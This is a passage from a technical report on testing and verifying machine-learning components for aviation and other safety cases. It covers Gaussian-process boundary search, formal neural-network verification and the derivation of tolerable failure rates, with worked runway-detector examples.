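4. Test the undecided condition with the greatest ambiguity, $a(x)=\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)-|\mu(x)-h|$, and start again.

The ambiguity is high when the estimate is both uncertain and close to the threshold. Bryan and colleagues set $\sqrt\beta$ to 1.96 and called the formula "straddle". Gotovos and colleagues also intersect all the intervals computed so far for each condition, and stop when every condition is decided. They allow a small tolerance $\epsilon$ around the threshold $h$, because a condition exactly at $h$ would otherwise never be decided.

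### A worked example with visibility

Suppose the company wants to find, to the nearest kilometre, the visibility between 5 and 20 km at which its detector reaches 95 percent. Each test uses 5,000 independent simulated approaches, so the example ignores chance errors. The calculation uses log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which keep every estimate between 0 and 100 percent. The 95 percent requirement becomes 2.94 on this scale.

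The simplest Gaussian process draws a straight line between neighbouring results at $a$ and $b$. If the log-odds typically drift by 0.5 over one kilometre and by 1 over four, and $\sqrt\beta$ is 2, the interval around that line extends in each direction by

$$\sqrt{\frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}}$$

The first two tests, at visibilities of 5 and 20 km, give success rates of 60 and 99 percent, or 0.41 and 4.60 in log-odds. At 14 km, the line between these two results is at 2.92, and the interval extends $\sqrt{9\times6/15}=1.90$ on either side, which allows success rates from 74 to 99 percent. No other visibility has greater ambiguity, so the company tests 14 km next.

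| Test | Visibility | Success rate | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 and 20 km | 60% and 99% | 19–20 km | 5–8 km | 9–18 km |
| 3 | 14 km | 98% | 14–20 km | 5–8 km | 9–13 km |
| 4 | 11 km | 97% | 11, 14–20 km | 5–8 km | 9, 10, 12, 13 km |
| 5 | 10 km | 96% | 10, 11, 14–20 km | 5–8 km | 9, 12, 13 km |
| 6 | 9 km | 91% | 10, 11, 14–20 km | 5–9 km | 12, 13 km |
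| 7 | 12 km | 97.5% | 10–20 km | 5–9 km | none |

The Gaussian process needs seven tests instead of the sixteen in a full grid. Bisection would have needed only six, but it assumes that the success rate crosses 95 percent once. The Gaussian process doesn't assume this, and its formulas also work with several variables.

### How many tests it saves

Bryan and colleagues compared ways of choosing the next test on invented functions. The table gives the average number of tests before the model put 99 percent of points on the correct side of the threshold, or 95 percent for the function of four variables:

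| Choice of next test | Smooth, 2 variables | With jumps, 2 variables | Smooth, 4 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Most uncertain point | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

Choosing the point most likely to be on the wrong side of the boundary, regardless of how informative a test there would be, did not work reliably. In two dimensions, this method never reached the target within 10,000 tests because it kept returning to the part of the boundary it had already found.

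They then applied straddle to a problem in cosmology, to find which values of seven physical parameters fit measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. An earlier study had used a grid of 5.6 million points. Straddle used 603,384 points and found a region of fitting values that contained 5,488 of them and none of the grid's. The search started from several hundred thousand random simulations that the team had already run, which may partly explain the result.

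Gotovos and colleagues tested their algorithm on internet delays to 1,568 servers and on algae in Lake Zurich. It did about as well as straddle, and both clearly beat testing the most uncertain point. The algorithm also guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every label is correct for some threshold within $\epsilon$ of $h$. But this requires $\beta_t=2\ln(|D|\pi^2t^2/6\delta)$ at test $t$, where $|D|$ is the number of candidates. With 10,000 candidates, 100 tests and $\delta=0.05$, $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ is 6.6. Gotovos and colleagues set $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ to 3 in their experiments because the theoretical value is so conservative, and the guarantee therefore did not cover their results.

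A real test aircraft can't land after each condition to wait for an analysis. But $\sigma$ depends only on where the tests are, not on their results, so a planner can choose several tests before flying any of them. After choosing each test, the planner reduces the uncertainty around it as if it had been flown, then chooses the next. For the lake, planning 30 measurements at a time cut the distance a boat would have to travel to less than a sixth.

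These searches treat the two sides of the boundary alike. An applicant for approval cares more about showing that a large region is acceptable. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) therefore choose the test that should add most to the volume identified as above the threshold, and they include a term that favors exploring uncertain areas.

### NASA's search for safe regions

NASA researchers have applied boundary search to a network that steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the wing sends pictures to the network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A simple controller then turns the front wheel. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) reports that one simulated run takes about 3 minutes. At that rate, a grid like Phan and colleagues' would take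 23 years even with two variables.

The NASA tool is SYSAI, short for System Analysis using Statistical AI. Instead of one Gaussian process for the whole space, it uses a collection of decision trees that divide the space into boxes, with a simple model in each box. Disagreement among the trees shows where the model is uncertain. He (2015), in *Analyzing high-dimensional thresholds for fault detection and diagnosis*, gives the rule for choosing the next test. If $y(x)$ is the uncertain prediction of success, on a scale where 0.5 marks the boundary, the value of a test at $x$ is the average of

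$$I(x)=\varepsilon^2(x)-\min\{(y(x)-0.5)^2,\ \varepsilon^2(x)\},\qquad \varepsilon(x)=\alpha\,\sigma(x)$$

This is zero when the prediction is far from 0.5, and largest when it is near 0.5 and the uncertainty $\sigma$ is high.

SYSAI then fits simple shapes, such as planes and spheres, to the boundary. The shapes are meant to lie close to the estimated boundary, cover all of it and avoid duplicating one another. A sphere in three variables takes only four numbers, three for the centre and one for the radius. An engineer can check it much more easily than a list of thousands of points, and a monitor on the aircraft can test whether current conditions lie inside it. However, a shape can include unsafe conditions wherever the true boundary dips inside it, so a safety case would need a margin.

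He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, varied the aircraft's starting position and heading. A run succeeded if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centre line. Almost no runs succeeded when that distance was 30 feet, about half did at 40 feet, and all did at 50 feet. At 40 feet, runs that started left of the centre line succeeded much more often than runs that started right of it, possibly because of a gap in the training data or a problem with the camera's position.

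In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues tested a network under faults and unusual conditions. They placed a small black square on the picture to imitate dirt on the lens. In most positions it made little difference, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could greatly increase the steering error. They also varied the time of day. The network had trained on pictures from 9 a.m., and its success rate stayed high until about 1 p.m., then dropped sharply when the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. The hour matters here only because the shadow's position depends on it, so a limit on the hour would be wrong at another time of year or on a runway pointing another way.

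### Scenario search and a runway detector

Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Generation of Challenging Scenarios for Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for a different boundary, where a small change in the scenario moves the vehicle from one mode of performance to another, for example from reaching its goal to giving up and returning. They ran an autonomous vehicle's software through complete simulated missions, scored the outcomes, and concentrated the search on scenarios near such changes. A clustering algorithm then grouped the scenarios by mode. This method needs no value of $h$, but it doesn't determine which outcomes are acceptable. It gives engineers pairs of nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes, which are useful for finding out why the software changed its decision.

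In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They simulated approaches that varied in distance and glide slope. Each simulation ended in success or failure, and a Gaussian process turned these results into a map of failure probability. Each round added three kinds of test: one where the map was most uncertain, one at the predicted boundary of failure, and one inside the predicted failure region, with preference for conditions likely to occur in flight.

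Moss and colleagues also used the finished map to calculate an overall failure probability by importance sampling, a technique for rare events. They report more accurate estimates than other methods, with orders of magnitude fewer simulations. The method needs fewer simulations because it uses the map in place of the simulator, so the estimate leaves out any failure region missing from the map.

### Jumps and isolated pockets

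All these searches save tests by assuming that performance changes gradually. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, explain what goes wrong when it jumps. Suppose the detector succeeds 99 percent of the time above 8 km visibility and 60 percent below. No visibility gives exactly 95 percent, so there is no level for the search to find, although the boundary is perfectly clear. A smooth Gaussian process also turns the jump into a slope and can put the crossing in the wrong place. (The CDAO had this kind of response in mind when it warned about designed experiments.)

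Betti and colleagues therefore discard the exact performance and keep only which side of the threshold each result is on. They train a support vector machine, a classifier that places its border as far as possible from both groups of points. Its formula is

$$g(x)=\sum_{i} \alpha_i\,y_i\,K(x_i,x)+b$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for an acceptable result and −1 for an unacceptable one, $K$ measures similarity, and the border is where $g(x)=0$. Only the points closest to the border have weights $\alpha_i$ above zero. The algorithm then generates many candidates along the current border and tests a widely spaced selection of them, so it doesn't keep refining the same stretch. In simulations with jumps, this generally located boundaries better than Gaussian processes for the same number of tests, and its advantage over other classifiers grew with the number of variables and the curvature of the boundary.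 It assumes, however, that each test gives a definite answer without noise.

An isolated pocket of failure is more dangerous than a jump at the main boundary. In the visibility example, the search accepted everything from 14 to 20 km after testing only the two ends. If the detector had dropped to 80 percent between 16 and 18 km, the company would never have known. Zanette and colleagues prove that their search eventually explores even if its assumptions are wrong, but this can take far more tests than any budget allows.

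Testers can guard against pockets of failures that the search missed by reserving some random tests for the region it accepted. If a pocket fills 5 percent of the region and any test inside it reveals the failure, 59 random tests have a 95 percent chance of finding it. A pocket that fills 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 tests for the same chance.

### Noise, more variables and an imperfect simulator

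Boundary search concentrates tests near the boundary, where it takes the most tests to decide whether performance is acceptable. Suppose the company wants an 80 percent chance of showing, at 95 percent confidence, that the success rate under some condition is above 95 percent. It needs about 120 approaches if the true rate is 99 percent, but about 2,700 if the true rate is 96 percent. A wider tolerance $\epsilon$ avoids most of these tests but locates the boundary less exactly. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (2018) compares models and selection rules designed for noisy results, on problems with one to six variables.

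More variables also weaken the method, since each test then informs a smaller share of the space. Gotovos and colleagues' theorem shows how quickly the guarantee fades. For the smooth similarity function above, the search is certain to finish after $T$ tests only when

$$\frac{T}{(\ln T)^{d+2}}\ge\frac{C}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of variables and $C$ is a constant. With ten variables, the left side doesn't even begin its lasting rise until $T$ passes about 160,000. Actual searches usually finish much sooner than the theorem requires, but testers then have no proof that the labels are right. It is usually better to find the three or four variables that matter with a screening experiment and search only those.

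The simulator can do more damage than either of these. If it overstates performance by $\delta$, the boundary moves by roughly

$$\Delta x\approx\frac{\delta}{|f'(x)|}$$

so a small error moves it a long way where the curve is nearly flat. In the earlier flight check, the detector found the runway in 88 of 100 real approaches at 10 km visibility, compared with 96 percent in simulation. If the same gap in log-odds applies at every visibility, the detector reaches 95 percent at about 16 km instead of 10. The uncertainty in the flight result makes the position of the boundary vaguer still. A true rate of 94 percent at 10 km would put it just below 11 km, while a true rate of 80 percent would mean that no visibility in the ODD is good enough. After seven careful simulated tests, the company should spend its flying hours near the simulated boundary and beyond it on the supposedly safe side.

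### Demand scales for language models

To locate a boundary for a language model, a tester has to create the axes by rating how demanding each question is, because questions have no physical conditions such as visibility or sun angle to use as axes.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method that rates questions on 18 scales for demands such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular fields. Most scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model rates each question using written descriptions of the levels. The researchers used ADeLe to rate about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks and compared the ratings with the answers of 15 language models.

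Plotting success against demand gives a falling curve. If it follows the usual S-shape, the success rate at demand $d$, and the highest demand at which success is still at least $h$, are

$$p(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{a(d-\theta)}},\qquad d_h=\theta-\frac1a\ln\frac{h}{1-h}$$

Here $a$ is the steepness and $\theta$ is the demand at which the model succeeds half the time, which Zhou and colleagues use as the measure of its ability. For a model with an ability of 4 and a steepness of 1.5, $d_h$ is 3.1 if the required success rate is 80 percent and 2.0 if it is 95 percent. The demand at which this model succeeds 95 percent of the time is therefore about two levels below the demand at which it succeeds half the time.

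The ratings also predict results on individual questions. A separate program that saw only the 18 demand levels predicted with about 88 percent accuracy whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would answer correctly. It did better than predictors that worked from the text of the question, especially on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data. The value of 88 percent accuracy depends on the model's own success rate, since always predicting "correct" for a model that is right 80 percent of the time scores 80 percent. For setting limits, it matters more whether the model correctly answers 95 percent of the questions for which the program predicts a 95 percent chance of success.

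Demand is much harder to measure reliably than visibility. An instrument can measure a visibility of two kilometres, but a reasoning level of 3 depends on the wording of the scale and on the model that applies it. Questions with the same 18 ratings can still differ in phrasing, or in whether the answer appeared in a model's training data. A low demand rating also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, found that the models of that time had no range of easy questions that they answered without mistakes. If accuracy levels off at 93 percent on easy questions, no region meets a 95 percent requirement, but the S-shaped formula above would wrongly give one.

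*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from the evaluation group METR, rates tasks, mostly in software, on a single scale based on how long they take a skilled person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now long out of date, succeeded half the time on tasks of around 50 minutes, but the limit for 80 percent success was only about 15 minutes. Working time combines many sources of difficulty, so a model may still fail at a short task. But anyone can measure working time, and it gives managers a limit that is easy to apply if their tasks resemble those in the test.

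## Bounds proven for every input in a region

Boundary search can miss failures that lie between two test points. A proof can rule them out, but it needs a limit on how much the network's output can change between those points.

### Test points and a limit on steepness

The oldest method takes this limit from a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs. Suppose engineers test a network on a regular grid with spacing $h$ in $n$ variables. No input is further than $h\sqrt n/2$ from the nearest grid point, so if $e(x)$ is the network's error and $L_e$ its Lipschitz constant,

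$$\max_x|e(x)|\le \max_i|e(x_i)|+\frac{L_e\,h\sqrt n}{2}$$

where the $x_i$ are the grid points. With one variable, test points 1 km apart, errors of at most 2 units at those points and an error that changes by at most 3 units per km, the error can't exceed 3.5 units anywhere. Halving the spacing lowers the limit to 2.75.

Engineers can calculate a Lipschitz constant from the network's weights by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. The result is often far too high. Six layers that can each triple a distance give a constant of 3⁶ = 729, even if no distance triples at every layer. A constant ten times too high requires a grid ten times finer in every direction.

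*Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) used Lipschitz constants to bound the output and error of networks that replace lookup tables in flight control. At the time, the US Federal Aviation Administration was qualifying a software tool based on this work.

The method is practical only with a few inputs. In the patent application *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, Zakrzewski (2004) counts the test points needed when engineers divide each input's range into 20 intervals. Five inputs need 4.08 million points, which a computer doing 20 million evaluations a second can test in a fifth of a second. Ten inputs need $1.67\times10^{13}$ points, which would take just under 10 days. Twenty inputs would take over 400 billion years. Zakrzewski therefore proposes random sampling.

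### Following a range through the network

Newer verifiers calculate how a whole range of inputs passes through the layers. Take a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, and the output

$$y=\text{relu}(a-b)+\text{relu}(b-a)$$

The function relu, the most common activation function in modern networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Interval propagation computes the range of possible values at each step. The difference $a-b$ lies between −1 and 1, so relu$(a-b)$ lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for relu$(b-a)$, and adding the two upper bounds gives an upper bound of 2 on $y$.

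The true maximum is 1. When $a-b$ is positive, $b-a$ is negative, so the two terms can't both be 1. The interval calculation lost this connection when it treated them separately. Splitting on the sign of $a-b$ restores it:

| Case | relu(a−b) | relu(b−a) | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≥ b | a−b | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| a < b | 0 | b−a | 0 to 1 |

Splitting the input region also tightens the interval bound. Splitting the range of $a$ at 0.5 gives a bound of 1.5 on each half, and splitting the ranges of both inputs at 0.5 gives a bound of 1 on each quarter.

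Another way to tighten the bound is to keep formulas instead of plain numbers. If the input $x$ of a relu lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

$$\text{relu}(x)\le\frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}$$

Here $l=-1$ and $u=1$, so the two terms are at most $(a-b+1)/2$ and $(b-a+1)/2$. These two bounds add up to exactly 1 because $a$ and $b$ cancel, so no splitting is needed. In larger networks, these straight-line bounds are somewhat loose, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer.

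A branch-and-bound verifier first bounds the output over the whole region and stops if the bound meets the requirement. Otherwise it searches for an input that breaks the requirement. If it finds none, it splits the region, either by dividing an input's range or by fixing the sign of one ReLU's input, and repeats the process on each piece. The result is a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of signs, but a single tight bound can prove the requirement for a very large number of them at once.

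### Collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu, a relative of the climb-advice system VerticalCAS, gives aircraft turning advice. It has 45 networks, each with five inputs that describe the encounter and 300 relus in six layers. Researchers have used these networks to compare verifiers since 2017, when Katz, Barrett and colleagues published ten requirements for them. One requirement is that the network must not report that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four requirements apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 cases to verify.

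The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three verifiers have now settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. The verifiers proved the requirement in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

These proofs come close to what a test engineer wants, because the inputs are physical quantities and each proof covers a continuous range of encounters. But each requirement concerns a single piece of advice, while whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft respond.

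### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The competition ran 13 verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 questions, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows the winner's results on some of the tasks:

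| Task | Trained parameters | Time limit per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to the difficulty of verification. The transformers have less than a thousandth of VGG16's parameters, but they contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and the organisers of the transformer task had removed the easy questions. Some of the VGG16 questions allow only one pixel to change.

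Verifiers also contain bugs. Another program, Act, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but those questions exclude nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so they would rarely reveal a false proof. Act also gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers marked as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner had one.

Many verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs it rounds at every step, so an output proven to be just within the limit can fall outside it. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

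### Error bounds for a power grid

A proof can also limit the size of an error. Azimian, Moshtagh and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Verification of Performance of Deep Neural Network Based Time-synchronized Distribution System*, studied networks that estimate the voltage throughout a local power grid from a few sensors. For one state of the grid, with correct sensor values $z^{\text{ref}}$ and correct voltages $x^{\text{ref}}$, they calculated the largest error that faulty readings could cause:

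$$\max_z\ |x_i(z)-x_i^{\text{ref}}|\quad\text{subject to}\quad |z_j-z_j^{\text{ref}}|\le\alpha\ \text{ for every sensor value } j$$

The limit $\alpha$ corresponds to a sensor error of 0.05 percent. To make the problem solvable, they described each relu, with input $v$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $w$, by a switch $r$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$w\ge0,\qquad w\ge v,\qquad w\le u\,r,\qquad w\le v-l(1-r)$$

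With $r=1$ these conditions force $w=v$, and with $r=0$ they force $w=0$. A standard branch-and-bound solver then searches over the switches.

The calculated worst error was larger than the largest error on the test data at every reported node, including 642 nodes of a real city's grid. This was inevitable because the calculation covers every permitted sensor error, including those in the test data. It is more informative to calculate how large the sensor error must be to produce a given voltage error. In a 34-node grid, sensor readings had to be wrong by at least 0.82 percent, 16 times the permitted error, before any reported voltage estimate was off by 1 percent.

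The smaller grid's network has only two layers of 30 units because the worst-case running time doubles with each added unit. To save more time, Azimian and colleagues assumed that units that were always on, or always off, during training would stay that way. A unit that stayed off in training could still turn on for some other input, so the proof is incomplete unless separate bounds rule this out. The proofs cover sensor errors only around recorded or simulated states of the grid, not the states in between.

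### Small pixel changes and real conditions

For image networks, most proofs cover an even narrower region, which contains every image made by changing each pixel of one picture independently by up to $\varepsilon$. In the competition's image tasks, $\varepsilon$ is mostly between 1 and 15 of the 255 steps from black to white.

Haze changes a picture far more than that. In the thickest haze of the runway company's ODD, grass 500 m from the camera keeps 68 percent of its contrast. If the grass has a brightness of 0.2 and the haze 0.8, the grass brightens by 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.19, or 49 steps. The company could ask for a proof with $\varepsilon=49$, but that region also contains pictures in which every pixel is randomly 49 steps lighter or darker. A detector that works in haze might fail on such static, and then no proof exists. A picture of a new runway differs even more from the company's existing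 pictures, so proofs around those pictures don't apply to it.

Proofs about text have a similar problem. In one of the competition's tasks, a small classifier must give the same answer throughout a box drawn around the numerical codes of a sentence and its paraphrases. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence.

### Proofs over physical variables

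A better region varies a condition of use and lets the pixels follow. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did this for small networks that steer a simulated car. At each position on the road they captured a clear picture and one with fog, night or low sun, then blended the two:

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{cond}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le1$$

At each position, the verifier had one unknown number, $s$, instead of thousands of pixels. It split the range of $s$ into 16 pieces and bounded how far the steering could deviate from its value in clear air. The acceptance limit was an average deviation that would take the car out of its lane if it lasted 1.85 seconds.

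The worst strength was sometimes in the middle of the range. For a network trained only in clear conditions, on a simulated city road, the drift as a multiple of the limit was:

| Condition | At full strength | At the worst strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at s = 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at s = 0.60 |

Both conditions would have passed a check done only at full strength, but the car left its lane in both. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate strengths. That explanation doesn't fit, because they drove the laps at full strength, where the calculated drift was acceptable. It is more likely that average drift misses some failures. The researchers have not yet driven laps at the intermediate strengths.

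Another network also failed the proof, even though it drove safely in fog and at night. In the proof, the fog could have a different strength at each of the 133 positions, and some combinations broke the limit. Real fog can vary along a road, but not in whatever pattern is worst for the network.

Blending also fails to reproduce how real haze fades distant objects, so a proof over the blends would miss the hard part of the runway company's problem. A half-and-half blend of clear air and 5 km visibility leaves nearby grass with 84 percent of its contrast, close to the 82 percent it would have at a real visibility of 10 km. But a runway 5 km away would keep 51 percent of its contrast in the blend and only 14 percent at a real visibility of 10 km.

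Camera movement is easier to describe exactly. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) use the geometric formula that relates two views of a flat surface. As the camera turns, each pixel's brightness follows a curve. They sample the curve, fit straight lines above and below it, and use a Lipschitz constant to move the lines until the curve can't cross them between samples. The old grid method is practical again because only one variable changes at a time.

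The method was tested on a network that decides whether a runway is visible. It proved that the answer stayed constant for 16 percent of test pictures when the camera moved by up to 10 cm, and for 1 percent when it rotated by up to 1 degree. These movements are very small for an aircraft, which covers 10 cm in 1/400 of a second when approaching at 40 metres per second. The answer may also be constant for some of the other pictures, because the lines allow slightly more than real movement can produce. The network had no special training for robustness. The method assumes a flat scene in which nothing blocks the view.

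A generative network can keep the region close to plausible pictures. One competition task joins a picture generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that control the rest of the scene. Nine verifiers settled all 60 questions about it. These proofs cover every picture that the generator can produce within the given input ranges, but no others. If the generator never learned to draw wet asphalt, for example, the proofs don't cover wet asphalt. A safety case would therefore need evidence that the generator can produce the pictures the camera will take.

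### Failure probabilities and robustness radii

Some guarantees lie between a proof and an ordinary test. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, allow a small share $\varepsilon$ of failures within a region $B$ around a picture (here $\varepsilon$ is a share, not a pixel change):

$$\frac{\text{volume of the inputs in } B \text{ with the right answer}}{\text{volume of } B}>1-\varepsilon$$

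Statistical methods test whether the failure rate in a region is at most $\varepsilon$ by sampling inputs from the region, which works for networks of any size. For $\varepsilon$ = 1 percent, 299 random samples without a failure are enough at 95 percent confidence.

Their sample-size formula needs correcting because it uses the variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ where it should use the standard deviation $\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$. With the uncorrected formula and $\varepsilon$ = 1 percent, a test designed to accept a bad region at most 5 percent of the time would accept a borderline one about 43 percent of the time. The exact binomial calculation avoids this problem.

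How the samples are drawn determines what the result means. Testing with random pixel noise reveals little about how a network handles haze. Even a tiny share of failures is too many if an attacker can search for them. The method is more useful for a blend or a camera angle, where testers can choose a realistic distribution.

A robustness radius describes each picture by the largest change that leaves its answer the same. Verifiers usually find a lower limit on it, and attacks find an upper limit. The distribution of radii over a test set is more informative than a single average. Durand and colleagues give one for 100 handwritten digits, with the camera turning sideways:

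| Turn of up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a proven answer | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

Half the pictures have a proven radius of more than 3 degrees, but about a quarter have one below 1 degree. A tester could check whether the pictures in that quarter have something in common.

Such a table combines a proof with a statistical bound. The proof holds for each of the 100 pictures. For a new picture from the same source, the chance of a proven radius of at least 1 degree is 76 percent, give or take about 8 points.

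Developers can train a network to have larger proven radii, but the network becomes less accurate. In the competition's CIFAR-10 tasks, a network trained for pixel changes of 2 steps classified 83.5 percent of pictures correctly, and 66.0 percent were proven to stay correct under those changes. For changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. An ordinary network in Mani and colleagues' tests classified 92.4 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

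### Do safe points make a safe region?

Huang and colleagues argue that one can learn little about a whole region from the safe radius around a test point. The radius depends on where the point lies, so a point near the edge of a large safe region has a small radius, which makes the whole region look fragile. In high dimensions, even a proven ball with a good radius covers almost none of the region. If the true safe region extends 10 percent further than the ball in every direction, the ball fills 75 percent of the region when there are three input variables and 0.007 percent when there are a hundred.

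The ball leaves out realistic inputs, such as a hazy picture of the same runway. Its share of the input space's volume may still be the wrong measure of coverage for pictures, since nearly all of that volume is static that no camera would record.

Azimian and colleagues point out that engineers often assume sensor errors follow a normal distribution, and that a test based on this assumption can be too optimistic when it is wrong. A proven bound holds for any distribution of errors, as long as no error exceeds the limit used in the proof. This is a good reason to use proofs for disturbances with a known maximum size, such as sensor noise.

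When a network has few inputs, verifiers can cover the whole region, which avoids the objection to checking only separate points. In another competition task, verifiers must determine whether a safety condition holds for every possible state of a controlled system with two to six variables. Three verifiers settled all 12 questions, proving that the condition held in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

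The runway detector has too many inputs for its developers to prove a bound for every input in a region. They could prove that camera noise within the manufacturer's limits won't change the detector's output on a particular picture, and repeat this for every test picture in a cell. They would still need enough independent pictures to show that the detector finds other runways in that cell.

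## Setting the limits of acceptable performance

The runway detector's requirement of 95 percent success has so far had no justification. Safety engineers derive such a limit from the harm that an authority will tolerate, working back to the performance the network must achieve.

### From tolerable harm to a limit on errors

Suppose the detector's job is to warn the pilot when satellite navigation is guiding the aircraft away from the runway. The aircraft is in danger only if the navigation is wrong, the detector misses the runway and the pilot fails to notice. If these events are independent, the rate of dangerous approaches is

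$$R=r\,f\,m$$

where $r$ is the chance that the navigation is wrong, $f$ the detector's failure rate and $m$ the chance that a pilot without a warning fails to notice. Let the authority tolerate one dangerous approach in a million. If the navigation is wrong once in 10,000 approaches and the pilot misses the error 20 percent of the time, then

$$f\le\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-4}\times0.2}=0.05$$

which is where the 95 percent comes from. If nobody on board could notice the error, the detector would have to succeed 99 percent of the time.

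The weak point is the assumption that the pilot and the camera fail independently, since haze hides the runway from both. EASA tells applicants who add a second, independent item for reliability to check that the two items' errors are uncorrelated.

The tolerable failure rate depends on how bad the outcome is. Aviation authorities allow a failure that slightly increases the crew's workload to occur about once in 1,000 flight hours. For a catastrophic failure on a large airliner, the limit is about once in a billion flight hours.

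### Twelve pictures of a no-entry sign

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, carries out this derivation for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The pilot is still expected to see the sign, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. Pai takes the allowed failure rate from an earlier assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues, which lets the network's part of the system miss signs on 4 flights in 10,000. An aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so the limit for each sign is 2 misses in 10,000.

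The system doesn't rely on a single picture. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes firmly needs about 66 metres to stop. The detector must see the sign from 85 metres, so it has about 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 pictures. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. If the network misses the sign in each picture with probability $p$, independently, the chance of no warning is

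$$P(\text{no warning})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

The chance of no warning reaches the system's limit of 2 in 10,000 signs when $p$, the probability that the network misses a sign in a single picture, is 12.4 percent. Pai sets the maximum miss rate per picture a little lower, at 10 percent, where the chance of no warning is about 0.5 in 10,000.

The number of detections needed for a warning changes the limit considerably:

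| Detections needed, of 12 | Highest miss rate per picture |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 17% |
| 6 | 12.4% |
| 7 | about 8% |

Requiring fewer detections makes the network's task easier but causes more false warnings. Pai leaves false warnings for later work and says that omitting them makes the current requirements too optimistic.

Twelve pictures taken within 1.2 seconds are far from independent. Suppose 1 percent of signs are so faded that the network misses them in every picture, and the network misses the other signs in 9 percent of pictures. Its overall miss rate is 9.9 percent, which meets the requirement. But it gives no warning for 1 percent of signs, which is 50 times the permitted rate.

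Pai accepts that the pictures are correlated, but assumes independence only to set the requirements, and says testers must check those requirements with realistic sequences. Pai also argues that a network which meets the requirements will meet the safety objective. The faded signs show that the limit per picture can't ensure this, so testers must also check the limit per sign, which Pai lists as a requirement too. Checking it at 95 percent confidence takes 14,978 independent encounters with signs and no missed warnings.

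For the limit per picture, Pai calculates a sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution of errors:

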